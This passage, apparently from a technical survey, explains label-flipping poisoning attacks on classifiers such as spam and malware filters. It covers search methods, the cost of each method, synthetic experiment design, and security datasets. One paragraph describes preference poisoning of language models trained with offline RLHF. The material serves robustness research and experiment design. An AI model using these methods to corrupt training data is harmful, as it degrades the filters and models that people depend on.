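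$$z_s f_z(x_s)=1,\qquad \sum_{j}\alpha_j z_j=0.$$

Differentiating both conditions with respect to one label $z_\ell$ gives a set of linear equations, where S is the set of examples on the edge:

$$\sum_{j\in S}z_j\,k(x_s,x_j)\,\frac{\partial\alpha_j}{\partial z_\ell}+\frac{\partial b}{\partial z_\ell}=-\alpha_\ell\,k(x_s,x_\ell)-\mathbb{1}[s=\ell]\,\frac{f_z(x_s)}{z_s},\qquad \sum_{j\in S}z_j\,\frac{\partial\alpha_j}{\partial z_\ell}=-\alpha_\ell .$$

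Solving them shows how the weights and the offset b would shift, which the attacker uses to compute the gradient of the loss. After each step, the attacker moves any out-of-range labels back into the permitted range, retrains the SVM, and keeps the new labels as the best so far if the loss has not fallen. At regular intervals, the attacker turns the result into real flips by choosing the labels that have moved furthest from their original values: one label at the first interval, two at the second, and so on up to L. With 200 steps and a budget of 20, this happens every ten steps, and the attack takes about 200 retrainings. Starting each retraining from the previous solution makes it faster.

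If example ℓ lies safely outside the margin, its weight $\alpha_\ell$ is zero and it doesn't belong to S, so every term on the right-hand side of the equations is zero, and so is the gradient for its label. Changing that label slightly has no effect, but flipping it completely would change the boundary. alfa-cr can't detect this until other changes have turned the example into a support vector.

The hinge loss also only approximates the number of errors. Suppose one set of flips makes the SVM misclassify two training examples badly, each with a score of −9, and another makes it misclassify ten slightly, each with a score of −0.5. If all other losses are zero, the total is 20 for the first set and 15 for the second, so an attacker who maximises hinge loss could choose the first set even though it causes fewer errors.

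### alfa-tilt: turning the boundary

Xiao and colleagues adapted alfa-tilt from the 2011 attack by Biggio, Nelson and Laskov. The attacker generates many candidate sets of flips, trains an SVM on each, and keeps the set that turns the boundary furthest from its original direction. A larger turn should change more predictions. For example, if examples are spread evenly over a disc and the boundary passes through its centre, turning the boundary by an angle θ changes the predicted class of a fraction θ/180° of them, so a 36° turn changes one prediction in five.

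To build a candidate, the attacker draws a second, random boundary and gives each example the value

$$v_i=\frac{\alpha_i}{C}-\beta_1 s_i-\beta_2 q_i .$$

Here $s_i$ measures how far the example lies on the correct side of the clean boundary and $q_i$ how far it lies on the correct side of the random one, each divided by its largest value. The attacker flips the L examples with the lowest v. Xiao and colleagues set $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ to 0.1, so $\alpha_i/C$ has the most influence on v. This favours examples with zero weight, which alfa-cr can't account for at first.

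The attacker uses the random boundary to coordinate the flips. Suppose the clean boundary is vertical, with spam on the right, and the random one is horizontal, with its spam side at the top. The attacker then tends to flip spam at the top right and legitimate mail at the bottom left. This adds legitimate labels at the top and spam labels at the bottom, so the boundary learned from the tainted data turns towards the horizontal. The same number of uncoordinated flips might only push the boundary back and forth.

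Anyone implementing alfa-tilt from the published description should know that it contains what looks like a sign error. Xiao and colleagues print the objective as

$$\max_{z}\;\frac{\langle w',w\rangle}{\lVert w'\rVert\,\lVert w\rVert},$$

where w and w′ are the weight vectors before and after the attack. This is the cosine of the angle between them. It equals 1 when the boundary has not turned, 0 when it has turned by 90°, and −1 when the classifier has reversed completely. Maximising it would select the candidate that turns the boundary least, and making no flips at all would achieve the highest possible value. The last line of their algorithm also tells the reader to maximise this quantity. Yet their text says that the flips should force the boundary to rotate as much as possible, which requires a small cosine.

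The 2011 attack supports the text. According to Xiao and colleagues, it kept the candidate with the highest test error, so its selection step was plainly meant to find the most harmful set. The cosine later replaced the test error. An implementation should therefore minimise the cosine or, equivalently, maximise the angle. The mistake may exist only in print, and the code behind the published results may be correct.

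Even with the sign corrected, the angle can be a poor measure of error. Real examples aren't spread evenly, and a boundary that turns through an empty gap causes no new errors. If one-way flips shift the boundary far into the spam without turning it, w′ still points in the same direction as w, so the cosine stays at 1 however much spam gets through. An attacker who can flip labels in only one direction would do better to score candidates by the error they cause, as in 2011.

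### Growing a set of flips by trial and retraining

The most direct way to measure a flip's effect is to make it, retrain the classifier and count the errors. Xiao and colleagues' correlated-clusters attack does this for sets of flips, which it builds one label at a time. They use "correlated" loosely, for flips that do more damage together.

The attacker starts with a small number M of sets, each containing one random flip. For each set, they try adding about L other random flips, one at a time, and record the error after retraining. The most harmful of all these trials becomes a new set. The attacker then tries about L random changes to this new set, discards the least harmful set to keep the number at M, and repeats the process. If a set exceeds the budget, the attacker undoes the flip whose removal leaves the error highest. The attack returns the most harmful set found at any point.

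Keeping several sets may help the attacker find flips that look weak alone but work well in combination, because a flip with little effect may still start one of the M sets. The attack also counts actual mistakes on the correctly labelled training examples, so it avoids the preference for a few large losses over many small ones. However, this count is coarse, since one mistake in 200 examples is half a percentage point. Many single flips may change no prediction, which leaves the attacker choosing among ties.

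This attack is slow. With a limit of 20 flips, each new set needs about 21 trainings. Starting from ten sets and taking 100 steps would require about 2,300 trainings, plus those needed to decide which flips to undo. Xiao and colleagues found it was the strongest of their attacks overall, but alfa and alfa-tilt achieved similar results on two of five real datasets in far less time.

*Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* (Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu, 2018) uses a simpler and more thorough search. To choose the first flip, the attacker tries every training example in turn, flipping its label, retraining the classifier and measuring the loss on a separate validation set with correct labels. The attacker keeps the flip that gives the highest loss, then repeats the process on the remaining examples to choose each further flip. The search is greedy, meaning that it makes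 the best available choice at each stage and never revises it.

Because the attacker retrains for every trial, the search takes account of how each flip changes the classifier. For n examples and L flips, the number of trainings is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{L-1}(n-k)=nL-\frac{L(L-1)}{2}.$$

Choosing 20 flips among 100 examples, the largest budget in the experiments, takes 100 + 99 + … + 81 = 1,810 trainings. That is easy for a small linear classifier, and the flips multiplied its error by 2.8 to 6 on three datasets. But if the budget is a fixed percentage of the data, doubling the data roughly quadruples the number of trainings. Choosing 500 flips among 10,000 examples takes about 4.9 million. At a tenth of a second each, one attack would take five and a half days, and repeating it on ten random splits of the data would take eight weeks. Trying only 50 random candidates for each flip would take 25,000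 trainings, or about 42 minutes, but could miss better candidates.

Greedy search can also miss two flips that do little harm separately but a lot together, because it would never choose the first of them. The published algorithm always uses its full budget of L flips, even if every remaining flip would reduce the loss. The budget is only an upper limit, so the experimenter should keep the most harmful set of flips found during the search.

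Paudice and colleagues assume that the attacker has a validation set but cannot access the one the defender uses to tune a defence. However, they describe only one validation set for each split. It is cleaner to set aside separate examples for the attacker, the defender and the final test. Otherwise the attack and the defence are both tuned to the same 100 examples.

### When sorting finds the best set

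All these searches are approximate because the effect of one flip on an SVM depends on which other labels are flipped. If the effects added up, the attacker could just choose the flips with the largest effects. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* proves that this works for the systems it studies, where each flip reduces the winning class's lead by a fixed amount. Suppose the lead is 10 and the available flips reduce it by 5, 4, 3 and 1. The two largest remove only 9, so no pair can change the prediction. The three largest remove 12, so the smallest successful attack has three flips.

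Choosing flips can be hard even when their effects add up. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) studies language models trained on pairs of answers, where a label records which answer people preferred and a flip swaps the two. Each flip adds a fixed vector to the training gradient, whatever the model's current state. Training settles where the gradient is zero, so an attacker who wants a particular model must choose flips whose vectors cancel the gradient at that model, exactly or to within a small error. The attacker can calculate every vector in advance, without retraining. But the vectors point in many directions, and a long one may push the sum the wrong way, so picking the longest vectors doesn't solve the problem.

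### Choosing again in every round of training

El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi let the attacker choose new flips in each round. They look only for the flips that do the most harm in the next step of training, a narrower problem that sorting solves exactly.

In a round, the learner takes a batch of examples, calculates the gradient of the loss, and moves the parameters θ a small distance η against it. Let $g$ be the gradient with correct labels and $\tilde g$ the gradient after the flips. For a small step, the loss on the correctly labelled batch becomes approximately

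$$\mathcal{L}(\theta-\eta\tilde g)\;\approx\;\mathcal{L}(\theta)-\eta\,\langle g,\tilde g\rangle .$$

The attacker therefore makes the inner product $\langle g,\tilde g\rangle$ as small as possible. If the product becomes negative, the learner's step increases the loss it is supposed to reduce.

For softmax regression, a linear classifier for any number of classes, the gradient has one row $g_c$ for each class c. Changing example i from its correct label $y_i$ to the most harmful one reduces the inner product in proportion to

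$$\Gamma_i=\max_c\,\langle g_c,x_i\rangle-\langle g_{y_i},x_i\rangle .$$

The attacker calculates Γ for every example they control and flips the labels of those with the largest positive values, up to the budget. If the values are 0.9, 0.4, 0.1 and 0, an attacker who can flip two labels flips the first two, and one who can flip four still flips only three, because the last example already has the label that suits the attacker. The method requires no retraining, so it is fast enough to use during training.

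El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi prove that no other choice within the budget gives a smaller inner product in that round. The proof depends on mean aggregation, where the learner averages the gradients of all the examples, so each label affects only its own term in the average. In an earlier version of the paper, they ranked examples by $\max_c\langle g_c,x_i\rangle$ without subtracting the value for the correct label. That can waste flips on examples whose correct label is almost as useful to the attacker, so an implementation should use the newer rule.

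The theorem doesn't cover the damage at the end of training. The flip that does the most harm now may produce a model that later flips harm less, and El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi leave the best strategy for a whole training run to future work. The theorem is also about the inner product, not the error rate on new cases, and the inner product predicts the loss only for small steps. The theorem doesn't extend to learners that combine gradients in other ways, or to an attacker who, like the spammer, must choose all the flips before training starts.

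El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi tested the rule on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs), each with ten classes. They trained for 200 epochs with batches of 64 examples and averaged six runs. The chosen flips reduced accuracy substantially more than random flips with the same budget. They present this comparison in graphs and give no accuracy figures in the text, so it is better evidence that the chosen flips do more damage than of exactly how much more.

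In the earlier version, test accuracy in the ten-class experiments fell by 10 to 19% when the attacker could flip 5% of all labels. The standard deviation of the accuracy under attack rose from about 0.02 with two classes to 0.1 with ten. If that is the spread between runs, an average of six ten-class runs has a standard error of about four percentage points. The drop in accuracy would still be a real effect, but small differences between attacks would be unreliable.

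That figure comes from images with their original pixel values, while the current version scales every image to the same length. The inner product in Γ grows with the length of $x_i$, so without scaling, a few bright images can top the ranking merely because their pixel values are large. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi note that this can narrow the gap between chosen and random flips. An experimenter who compares the two should report how they scaled the features.

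The rule also did damage outside the conditions of the proof, on a small two-layer neural network and on learners that replace the mean with the median or with a trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest 10% of values. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi tested it against these learners at budgets from 5% to 45% and compared it with an established attack called Little Is Enough, in which dishonest participants send whatever gradients they like. Flipping labels had nearly the same effect, although it gives the attacker much less freedom. With scaled images, the attacker's gradients were on average 0.04% to 2.8% longer than those of honest participants, so a defender who looks for unusually long gradients would probably miss them.

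### Which methods to run

No method is reliably the most harmful, and the cheap ones sometimes win, so an experimenter should run several. Their costs differ enormously. For 20 flips among 200 examples, the number of SVM trainings needed to choose the flips is as follows:

| Method | Trainings | What the attacker uses to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0 | Chance |
| Nearest or farthest | 1 | Distance from the clean boundary |
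| alfa | About 6 to 11 | Difference in fit between the tainted and clean SVMs |
| alfa-cr | At least 21 | Hinge loss on the correct labels |
| alfa-tilt | 1, plus 1 per candidate | Angle between the old and new boundaries |
| Correlated clusters | About 21 per step | Mistakes on the training examples |
| Greedy search | 3,810 | Loss on a validation set |
| Exhaustive search | 1.6 × 10²⁷ | Any measure |

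With a few hundred examples, all of these methods except exhaustive search are practical to run. With tens of thousands, it is sensible to start with farthest-first and alfa, and then try greedy search over a random sample of candidates.

An attack that needs a lot of computing should also beat random search given the same amount of computing. Greedy search tests 3,810 classifiers in the example above. An experimenter could instead train 3,810 classifiers, each with a random set of 20 flips, and keep the set that causes the most error. If the errors are roughly normal, that set's error would be about 3.6 standard deviations above the average for random sets. If greedy search does no better, its success comes mainly from the number of attempts rather than how it picks flips.

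The attacks in the table are designed for indiscriminate damage, but some are easy to adapt. For a targeted attack, the experimenter can run greedy search with the targeted cases as the validation set. To model a spammer who can only relabel spam as legitimate, the experimenter can restrict greedy search, alfa and the baselines to flipping spam labels. alfa-tilt suits this second case poorly because it relies on flipping labels in both classes.

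An attack that works against an SVM may not work against other classifiers. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2022) describes attacks that use only the training data, such as the 2011 label-flip attack, as weak and often unsuccessful against deep networks. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi's results on their small network don't contradict this, because their attacker watches the training and adjusts the flips in every round. If flips chosen using an SVM do little damage to a neural network, that is weak evidence about how much damage flips chosen for the network itself would do.

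At each budget, the experimenter should compare the sets from all the methods on validation data, pick the most harmful, and only then measure the error it causes on the test set. Sets found at smaller budgets should stay in the comparison, because an attacker allowed to flip 20 labels can choose to flip only 10. If the best set of 20 causes a validation error of 18% and the best set of 10 causes 21%, the set of 10 is the strongest known attack at both budgets. One run of greedy search up to 20 flips also produces a set for every smaller budget, while alfa needs a new run for each.

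## Experiments on synthetic data

For synthetic data, the experimenter chooses a probability distribution for each class and has a computer draw examples from it. Every label is therefore correct, and the distributions determine the best possible boundary. With real data, when an attack raises a spam filter's test error to 20%, the experimenter can't tell how much of that error a better filter could have avoided, because nobody knows the lowest error possible on that mail. Some of the test labels may also be wrong.

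If each example has only two features, the experimenter can also plot the data, mark the flipped labels and see how the boundary moved. This is a good way to catch mistakes in attack code. For example, someone who implements alfa-tilt with the apparent sign error in its published objective would see that the boundary had barely turned.

Synthetic data let the experimenter change one property while holding the others fixed. Two real datasets with different numbers of features usually differ in size, class balance and overlap as well, so comparing them can't show which difference matters.

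### Setting up the experiment

The experimenter has six things to decide:

1. The distributions. A good start is one Gaussian (bell-shaped) cloud of points for each class, both with the same spread, because the best boundary is then a straight line. A second dataset with a curved boundary shows what flips do to a classifier that can bend.
2. The number of features. Two are enough for plots. When adding more, the experimenter should decide whether the new features carry information about the class or are pure noise, since the two cases can give opposite results.
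3. The overlap between the classes, which depends on the distance between their centres relative to their spread. It determines the error that no classifier can avoid.
4. The number of training examples and the share in each class. Equal classes can hide a weakness. Cannings, Fan and Samworth (2018), in *Classification with imperfect training labels*, flipped 30% of the labels at random and tested linear discriminant analysis, a classifier that models each class as a Gaussian cloud. With equal classes, its error approached the minimum as the training set grew. With a 90/10 split, it stayed well above the minimum however many examples they added.
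5. The budgets, as numbers and as shares. Twenty flips are 20% of 100 labels but only 10% of 200, so a change in the size of the training set also changes one of the two.
6. The number of repeats, each with newly drawn data. Every attack should face the same draws, so that a lucky draw doesn't favour one of them. Cannings and colleagues repeated each simulation 1,000 times with 1,000 test points, which kept the standard error of every error rate below 0.4 percentage points.

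The experimenter also has to decide whether to retune C for each setting. A value that suits 2 features may not suit 300, but retuning changes C along with the number of features. Either choice is reasonable if the experimenter reports it.

### Two overlapping classes

*Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise*, a 2011 paper by Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, includes an experiment simple enough to work out by hand. The two classes are Gaussians centred at −1 and +1 on one axis, each with a variance of 1/2. The attacker flips 10 of the 100 training labels.

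Let the malicious class be the one centred at +1, and suppose that both classes are equally common. By symmetry, the best boundary is the line halfway between the centres, at 0. It misclassifies a malicious point that falls below 0, more than one unit under its centre. The standard deviation is $\sqrt{1/2}\approx0.707$, so one unit is 1.414 standard deviations. If Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t, the unavoidable error is

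$$E_{\min}=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{1}{\sqrt{1/2}}\right)=\Phi(-1.414)\approx 7.9\%.$$

The harmless class has the same error rate. No classifier can do better on average, even with unlimited training data and no attacker.

With unequal classes the minimum changes. Let π be the share of malicious cases and Δ the distance between the centres in standard deviations, here 2.83. The formula that Cannings and colleagues give is then

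$$E_{\min}=(1-\pi)\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{1}{\Delta}\log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}-\frac{\Delta}{2}\right)+\pi\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{1}{\Delta}\log\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}-\frac{\Delta}{2}\right).$$

If only 10% of cases are malicious, the minimum error falls to 3.9%, but the best classifier has a false negative rate of 26% and a false positive rate of 1.4%. A filter can therefore have a low overall error and still miss a quarter of the spam.

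An experimenter should report the excess error, which is the measured error minus this minimum. Suppose an SVM trained on clean labels has an error of 8.4%, and 10 flips raise it to 12.4%. The error has grown by about half, but the excess error has grown from 0.5 points to 4.5, so nearly all the avoidable error comes from the attack. Reporting the excess in points is safer than reporting it as a ratio, because a ratio of two small numbers has a large sampling error, as Cannings and colleagues note about their own simulations.

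For a linear classifier, this design doesn't even require a test set. If σ is the standard deviation and μ the vector from the midpoint to the malicious centre, the exact error of a classifier with weights w and offset b is

$$E(w,b)=\tfrac12\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{w^\top\mu+b}{\sigma\lVert w\rVert}\right)+\tfrac12\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{w^\top\mu-b}{\sigma\lVert w\rVert}\right).$$

This gives the cost of any movement of the boundary:

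| Movement of the boundary | False negative rate | False positive rate | Error | Excess error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9% | 7.9% | 7.9% | 0 |
| Shift of 0.5 towards the malicious centre | 24.0% | 1.7% | 12.8% | 5.0 points |
| Shift of 1, onto the malicious centre | 50.0% | 0.2% | 25.1% | 17.3 points |
| Turn of 30° about the midpoint | 11.0% | 11.0% | 11.0% | 3.2 points |
| Turn of 60° about the midpoint | 24.0% | 24.0% | 24.0% | 16.1 points |

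Small movements of the boundary add little error because the best boundary runs through a region where the classes are already mixed. To add a lot of error, the attacker has to move the boundary a long way.

In the same design, an attacker who picks points at random does little damage. A point at position x on the axis is malicious with probability $1/(1+e^{-4x})$. If the attacker relabels 10 of the 50 malicious points as harmless, the threshold formula for one-way flips implies that an ideal learner would mark a point as malicious only if this probability exceeds 0.625. The boundary then moves from 0 to 0.13, and the error rises only to 8.2%. If an attack with the same budget raises an SVM's error to 15%, the rest of the damage comes from the attacker's choice of points and from the SVM having only 100 examples to learn from.

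### Random flips and the number of features

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov also ran an experiment with 300 features, 400 training points and 1,000 test points, in which they flipped up to 40% of the training labels at random. They needed that many features for each example because random flips otherwise increase an SVM's error only slightly.

A simpler classifier shows why. Multiply each training point by its label, +1 or −1, and average the results. On clean data the average points from the harmless centre towards the malicious one, and the classifier uses it as w. (An SVM with a very small C behaves similarly, because nearly every example gets the full weight.) If a fraction ε of the labels is wrong, the wrong ones cancel some of the right ones, and the average becomes

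$$w=(1-2\varepsilon)\,\mu+\text{chance error},$$

where the chance error in each feature has variance σ²/n. Flipping 40% of the labels shrinks the useful part to a fifth of its length. That alone is harmless, because a classifier's decisions depend on the direction of w and not its length. But the chance error doesn't shrink, so it now has five times as much influence on the direction, and every feature adds some. With d features, the error is approximately

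$$E\approx\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\lVert\mu\rVert}{\sigma}\Big/\sqrt{1+\frac{(d-1)\,\sigma^2}{n\,(1-2\varepsilon)^2\lVert\mu\rVert^2}}\right).$$

With 400 training points and the class centres and variance of the two-Gaussian design above, this gives the following error rates:

| Features | No flips | 20% flipped at random | 40% flipped at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.9% | 7.9% | 8.2% |
| 300 | 11.4% | 16.1% | 33.0% |

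These are calculations for the averaging classifier, not measurements on an SVM, but the pattern should be similar. Someone who tests random flips only in two dimensions could conclude that they are harmless.

Cannings and colleagues prove a related result for any classifier. If each label is wrong with probability ε, below one half and independent of everything else, then

$$\text{excess error on correct labels}=\frac{\text{excess error on noisy labels}}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

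When 30% of labels are flipped at random, a classifier whose error on the noisy labels is within 1 percentage point of the best possible is also within 2.5 points of the best possible error on the correct labels. More training data brings it closer to the best possible error on both. In the simulations with two features and equal-sized classes, an SVM trained with 30% of its labels wrong got close to the unavoidable error of 6.7%. The proof of the 2.5-point limit doesn't cover an attacker who chooses which labels to flip, because the label errors then depend on the examples.

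Adding features doesn't always increase the harm. Chatterji and Long (2020), in *Finite-sample Analysis of Interpolating Linear Classifiers in the Overparameterized Regime*, study a linear classifier that fits every training label, including the false ones, with the widest possible margin. Their noise can be adversarial, although the adversary has to fix a rule for corrupting labels before the training examples are drawn. When there are far more features than examples and the adversary may corrupt only a small enough share of the labels, their proof limits the error on correctly labelled new cases, with high probability, to

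$$\exp\!\left(-c\,\frac{\lVert\mu\rVert^4}{d}\right),$$

where c is a constant. The bound falls towards zero if the distance between the classes grows faster than the fourth root of the number of features. Sixteen times as many features would require a little over twice the distance.

This happens because the classifier can use irrelevant features to memorise the false labels. Each mislabelled example has a chance combination of values in those features that a new case is unlikely to share, so memorising the example hardly affects other predictions.

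Chatterji and Long also ran a simulation with 100 training examples, 5% of them mislabelled at random. A hundred features were weakly informative, and up to 2,900 more were set by coin toss. As they added these random features, the test error first fell and then rose. An experimenter who tested only two feature counts could therefore report either trend.

The theorem doesn't apply to the 300-feature design. For 400 examples and a 95% guarantee, it requires at least 1.4 million features, even if an unspecified constant in its conditions is as small as 1.

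### Straight and curved boundaries

Xiao and colleagues used two-dimensional data to compare the attacks described in the previous section. A straight line separates the classes perfectly in one dataset and a parabola does in the other, so the unavoidable error is zero in both. They trained SVMs with C = 1 on 200 points, using the linear kernel and then the RBF kernel with γ = 0.5. They flipped 20 labels and tested on 800 other points, with these error rates:

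| Attack | Straight boundary, linear kernel | Straight boundary, RBF kernel | Parabola, linear kernel | Parabola, RBF kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.25% | 2.25% | 25.5% | 2.5% |
| Random, worst of ten | 5.5% | 5.5% | 25.75% | 5.875% |
| Nearest-first | 4.125% | 6.25% | 25% | 6% |
| Farthest-first | 4.875% | 2.375% | 26.75% | 2.875% |
| alfa | 4.875% | 10.375% | 27.5% | 14.625% |
| alfa-cr | 8% | 14.5% | 26.875% | 13.125% |
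| alfa-tilt | 5.125% | 16.375% | 25% | 8.625% |
| Correlated clusters | 10% | 11.875% | 27.5% | 21.75% |

The largest increase in error is from 2.5% to 21.75%, or from 20 mistakes to 174 on 800 test points. With a test set of that size, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points, far too small to explain the increase. Smaller differences in the table are weaker evidence. For example, with a straight boundary and the linear kernel, the worst of ten random draws caused 44 mistakes, alfa-tilt 41 and alfa 39. Each figure seems to come from a single training set, so a different training set could easily change that order.

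Earlier theory recommended defending with bounded kernels, whose values can't exceed a fixed limit, and the RBF kernel results bear on that advice. With the linear kernel, an attacker who can edit features could place one training point a million units away and give it enormous influence. The RBF kernel never exceeds 1, so it limits the influence of any single point. Xiao and colleagues argue that this doesn't help against label flips, because the attacker doesn't move any points. The flipped points are ordinary ones whose influence the limit doesn't reduce, and they often lie in regions where many new cases fall.

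The table supports this argument. On the data with a straight boundary, both kernels began at 2.25% error, but the worst attack raised it to 16.4% with the RBF kernel and only 10% with the linear one. Xiao and colleagues suggest that a curved boundary may be easier to damage because flips can bend it locally. These results show that a bounded kernel doesn't guarantee protection, but they come from one pair of datasets and one setting of C and γ, so they don't show that RBF kernels are generally more vulnerable. A smaller γ would make the boundary stiffer.

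On the parabola, the attacks raised the linear kernel's error by at most 2 points, from 25.5% to 27.5%, and two of them slightly reduced it. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to the high starting error, which makes further damage difficult. The error starts high because a straight line can't follow a parabola. The RBF kernel's error rose by 19 points under the worst attack, but only to 21.75%, which is still lower than the linear kernel's error with no attack. The increase alone would make the linear kernel look far better, so experimenters should always report the error itself next to the increase.

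However, a high starting error doesn't always prevent further damage. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert ran a similar test in 2012 with 100 training points, so 20 flips changed 20% of the labels. The alfa attack raised a linear SVM's error on parabolic data from 23.5% to 48%, close to guessing, by turning the boundary almost 90°. The larger share of flipped labels probably explains much of the difference, though the two studies also used different training sets.

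The results for farthest-first also differ between the two studies. Against an RBF classifier on data with a straight boundary, the attack raised the error from 3.2% to 26.5% in the earlier study but caused only one extra mistake in the later one. Results from a single synthetic dataset with a single budget are therefore weak evidence for ranking attacks or kernels.

Flipping 20 labels at random barely changed the linear SVM's error on the straight boundary, which went from 1.8% to 1.9%, but it substantially increased the RBF classifier's error on the parabola, from 5.1% to 9.4%. The earlier study's statement that random flips hardly changed the error therefore fits the first result but not the second.

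### Checking an attack against the true optimum

None of these experiments shows how close an attack came to the worst possible set of flips. With a very small training set, the experimenter can find out. There are only 1,140 ways to choose 3 labels out of 20, so a computer can try them all:

1. Draw 20 points from the two-Gaussian design, train an SVM on the correct labels and calculate its error, $E_0$.
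2. Retrain the SVM on each of the 1,140 sets of three flips. Include the 20 single flips and 190 pairs too, because the budget is a maximum. The highest error is the true worst case, $E^*$.
3. Run the attack on the same 20 points and calculate the error $E(S)$ that its flips cause.
4. Repeat all this on at least 100 new draws.

At one millisecond per training run, each draw takes about 1.4 seconds. With the linear kernel, the exact formula gives every error rate without a test set. With the RBF kernel, 100,000 test points keep the standard error to about 0.1 percentage points when the error rate is near 10%.

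The attack's quality is the share of the possible damage that it achieves:

$$q=\frac{E(S)-E_0}{E^*-E_0}.$$

If the clean error is 10%, the worst case 34% and the error under attack 28%, then q is 18/24, or 75%.

The experimenter can use the same list of trained classifiers to find out why an attack falls short. For alfa-cr, they can look up which set of flips has the highest value of the surrogate objective. Suppose that set causes an error of 30%. Then 4 of the 6 points by which the attack missed the worst case are due to the surrogate, which ranks the wrong set highest. The other 2 are due to the search, which failed to find that set, and a better search algorithm could recover only those 2.

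Random choice is a strong baseline when there are only 1,140 triples. The best of 100 different random triples will rank about 11th on average. An attack that retrains the SVM 100 times should do better than that.

An attack that nearly always finds the worst case among 20 points may still do badly with 200, where the search is much harder. The experimenter can look for a trend by trying 4 flips among 30 points (27,405 sets) and 5 among 40 (658,008 sets, or about 11 minutes per draw). If q falls from 95% to 80% over this range, the attack probably misses much more of the possible damage in a full-sized experiment. A q that stays high is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the attack works well on larger training sets.

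### What Gaussian clouds leave out

Even an exact worst case on synthetic data applies only to an invented distribution, so the 21.75% error doesn't predict what flipping 10% of a real spam filter's labels would do. The calculations above assume that the features within a class vary independently, and how much error a flip causes depends heavily on that assumption. An email may have thousands of features, most of them zero and many of them related, because the same words tend to appear together.

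Draws from a Gaussian cloud are also independent, while spammers send the same message thousands of times and malware authors release many variants of one program. An attacker can hide a whole campaign of such copies or variants by flipping just over half of its labels, and experiments on Gaussian data can't test this attack because the data contain no campaigns. Real malicious cases also change over time as their creators react to filters, so the test data may come from a different distribution than the training data.

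An experimenter could add campaigns, related features and gradual change to a simulation, but would have to choose how large the campaigns are and how fast the spam changes. Those numbers would largely determine the measured damage, and only real data can supply them.

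## Choosing and cleaning real security data

Papers that test on real data sometimes use general machine-learning benchmarks instead of emails, programs or network traffic. Xiao and colleagues wrote about spam and malware, but their real datasets were benchmarks of this kind, including DNA sequences and seismic recordings. *Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack* (Bhargava and Stamp, 2025) describes them only as "real-world datasets". Paudice and colleagues used handwritten digits, breast cancer records and one spam collection. Non-security benchmarks are fine for comparing search algorithms, but they are poor evidence of how much damage flips would do to a spam filter, because nobody created their samples to get past a classifier.

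### Spam collections

Spambase, from 1999, is the smallest of the standard spam collections. It contains 4,601 emails, of which 39.4% are spam, according to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's documentation. Each email is represented by 57 numbers, mostly the frequencies of particular words and characters. According to the repository's *Spambase* page, the spam came from a postmaster and from people who had filed it, and the legitimate mail came from filed work and personal messages. Spambase is small enough to run even the slowest attacks on, but it doesn't include the emails' dates or original text.

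The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) produced larger collections for its spam filter competitions. TREC 2006c has 64,620 Chinese messages, 66% of them spam, according to *The TREC 2006 Spam Filter Evaluation Track* (Cormack, 2007). The legitimate messages came from a mailing list and the spam from a spam trap, an address that exists only to attract spam. TREC 2007 has 75,419 messages, 67% of them spam. *TREC 2007 Public Corpus* (Cormack and Lynam, 2007) describes these as all the messages one server received between 8 April and 6 July 2007. Human judges settled the labels, and filters received the messages in date order, according to NIST's *Proceedings* (2007). Both TREC collections contain raw messages rather than numerical features, so the experimenter chooses the features.

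TREC 2007 is the best of the three for a flip experiment because its spam and legitimate mail arrived at the same server over the same period. But it is 19 years old, and none of the three can represent present-day spam. Cormack notes that private mail is more realistic, while anyone can reuse public collections, and TREC 2006 used both. A 2026 study could do the same, using recent private mail for the main result and TREC 2007 for a version that others can repeat.

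### Malware collections

| Dataset | Collected | Contents | Features | Source of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicia | Early 2010s | 11,688 malicious Windows files in 48 families, none benign | Chosen by the experimenter | Sorting into families |
| Drebin | 2010–2012 | 5,560 malicious Android apps in 179 families, plus benign apps | Yes-or-no facts, such as which functions an app calls | Kaspersky's antivirus program |
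| EMBER, 2017 and 2018 versions | Up to 2018 | About a million files each: malicious, benign and unlabelled | Up to 2,381 numbers per file | VirusTotal results |
| EMBER2024 | September 2023 to December 2024 | 3,238,315 files, half of them malicious | 2,568 numbers per file | VirusTotal results |

Malicia has no benign files, so a flip can only swap one malware family for another. An experiment on this data therefore measures confusion between families, not how often malware passes as harmless. Bhargava and Stamp kept the seven families with at least 50 files, 8,054 files in all. One family has only 53 files and the largest has 4,360, so a classifier that always predicts the largest family is right 54% of the time.

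*AndroTruth* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the Drebin dataset. Many experiments use Drebin-215, a version reduced to 215 features, with 9,476 benign apps added so that 37% of the apps are malicious. *Ataques de Mudança de Rótulo no Contexto da Detecção de Malwares Android* (Pontes, Feitosa and colleagues) uses it as one of seven Android datasets in a label-flipping study.

EMBER describes each program by properties such as its size, the functions it imports and the statistics of its bytes. Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) present the latest version in *EMBER2024*. About 89% of its files are Windows programs, and the rest are Android apps, Linux programs and PDFs. The researchers can't release the files, but they provide code for downloading them from VirusTotal. They also include a "challenge" set of 6,315 malicious files that no antivirus product on VirusTotal detected at first.

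The older versions of EMBER are outdated. In *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, Košťál and Jureček (2026) ran a classifier trained on EMBER 2018 on two other malware collections, and it detected only 42.1% of the files in one and 73.4% in the other. Those collections also come from different sources than EMBER, so age may not explain the whole shortfall. Researchers still use the old data. For example, *EXE-Bench* (July 2026) trains all its detectors on EMBER 2017.

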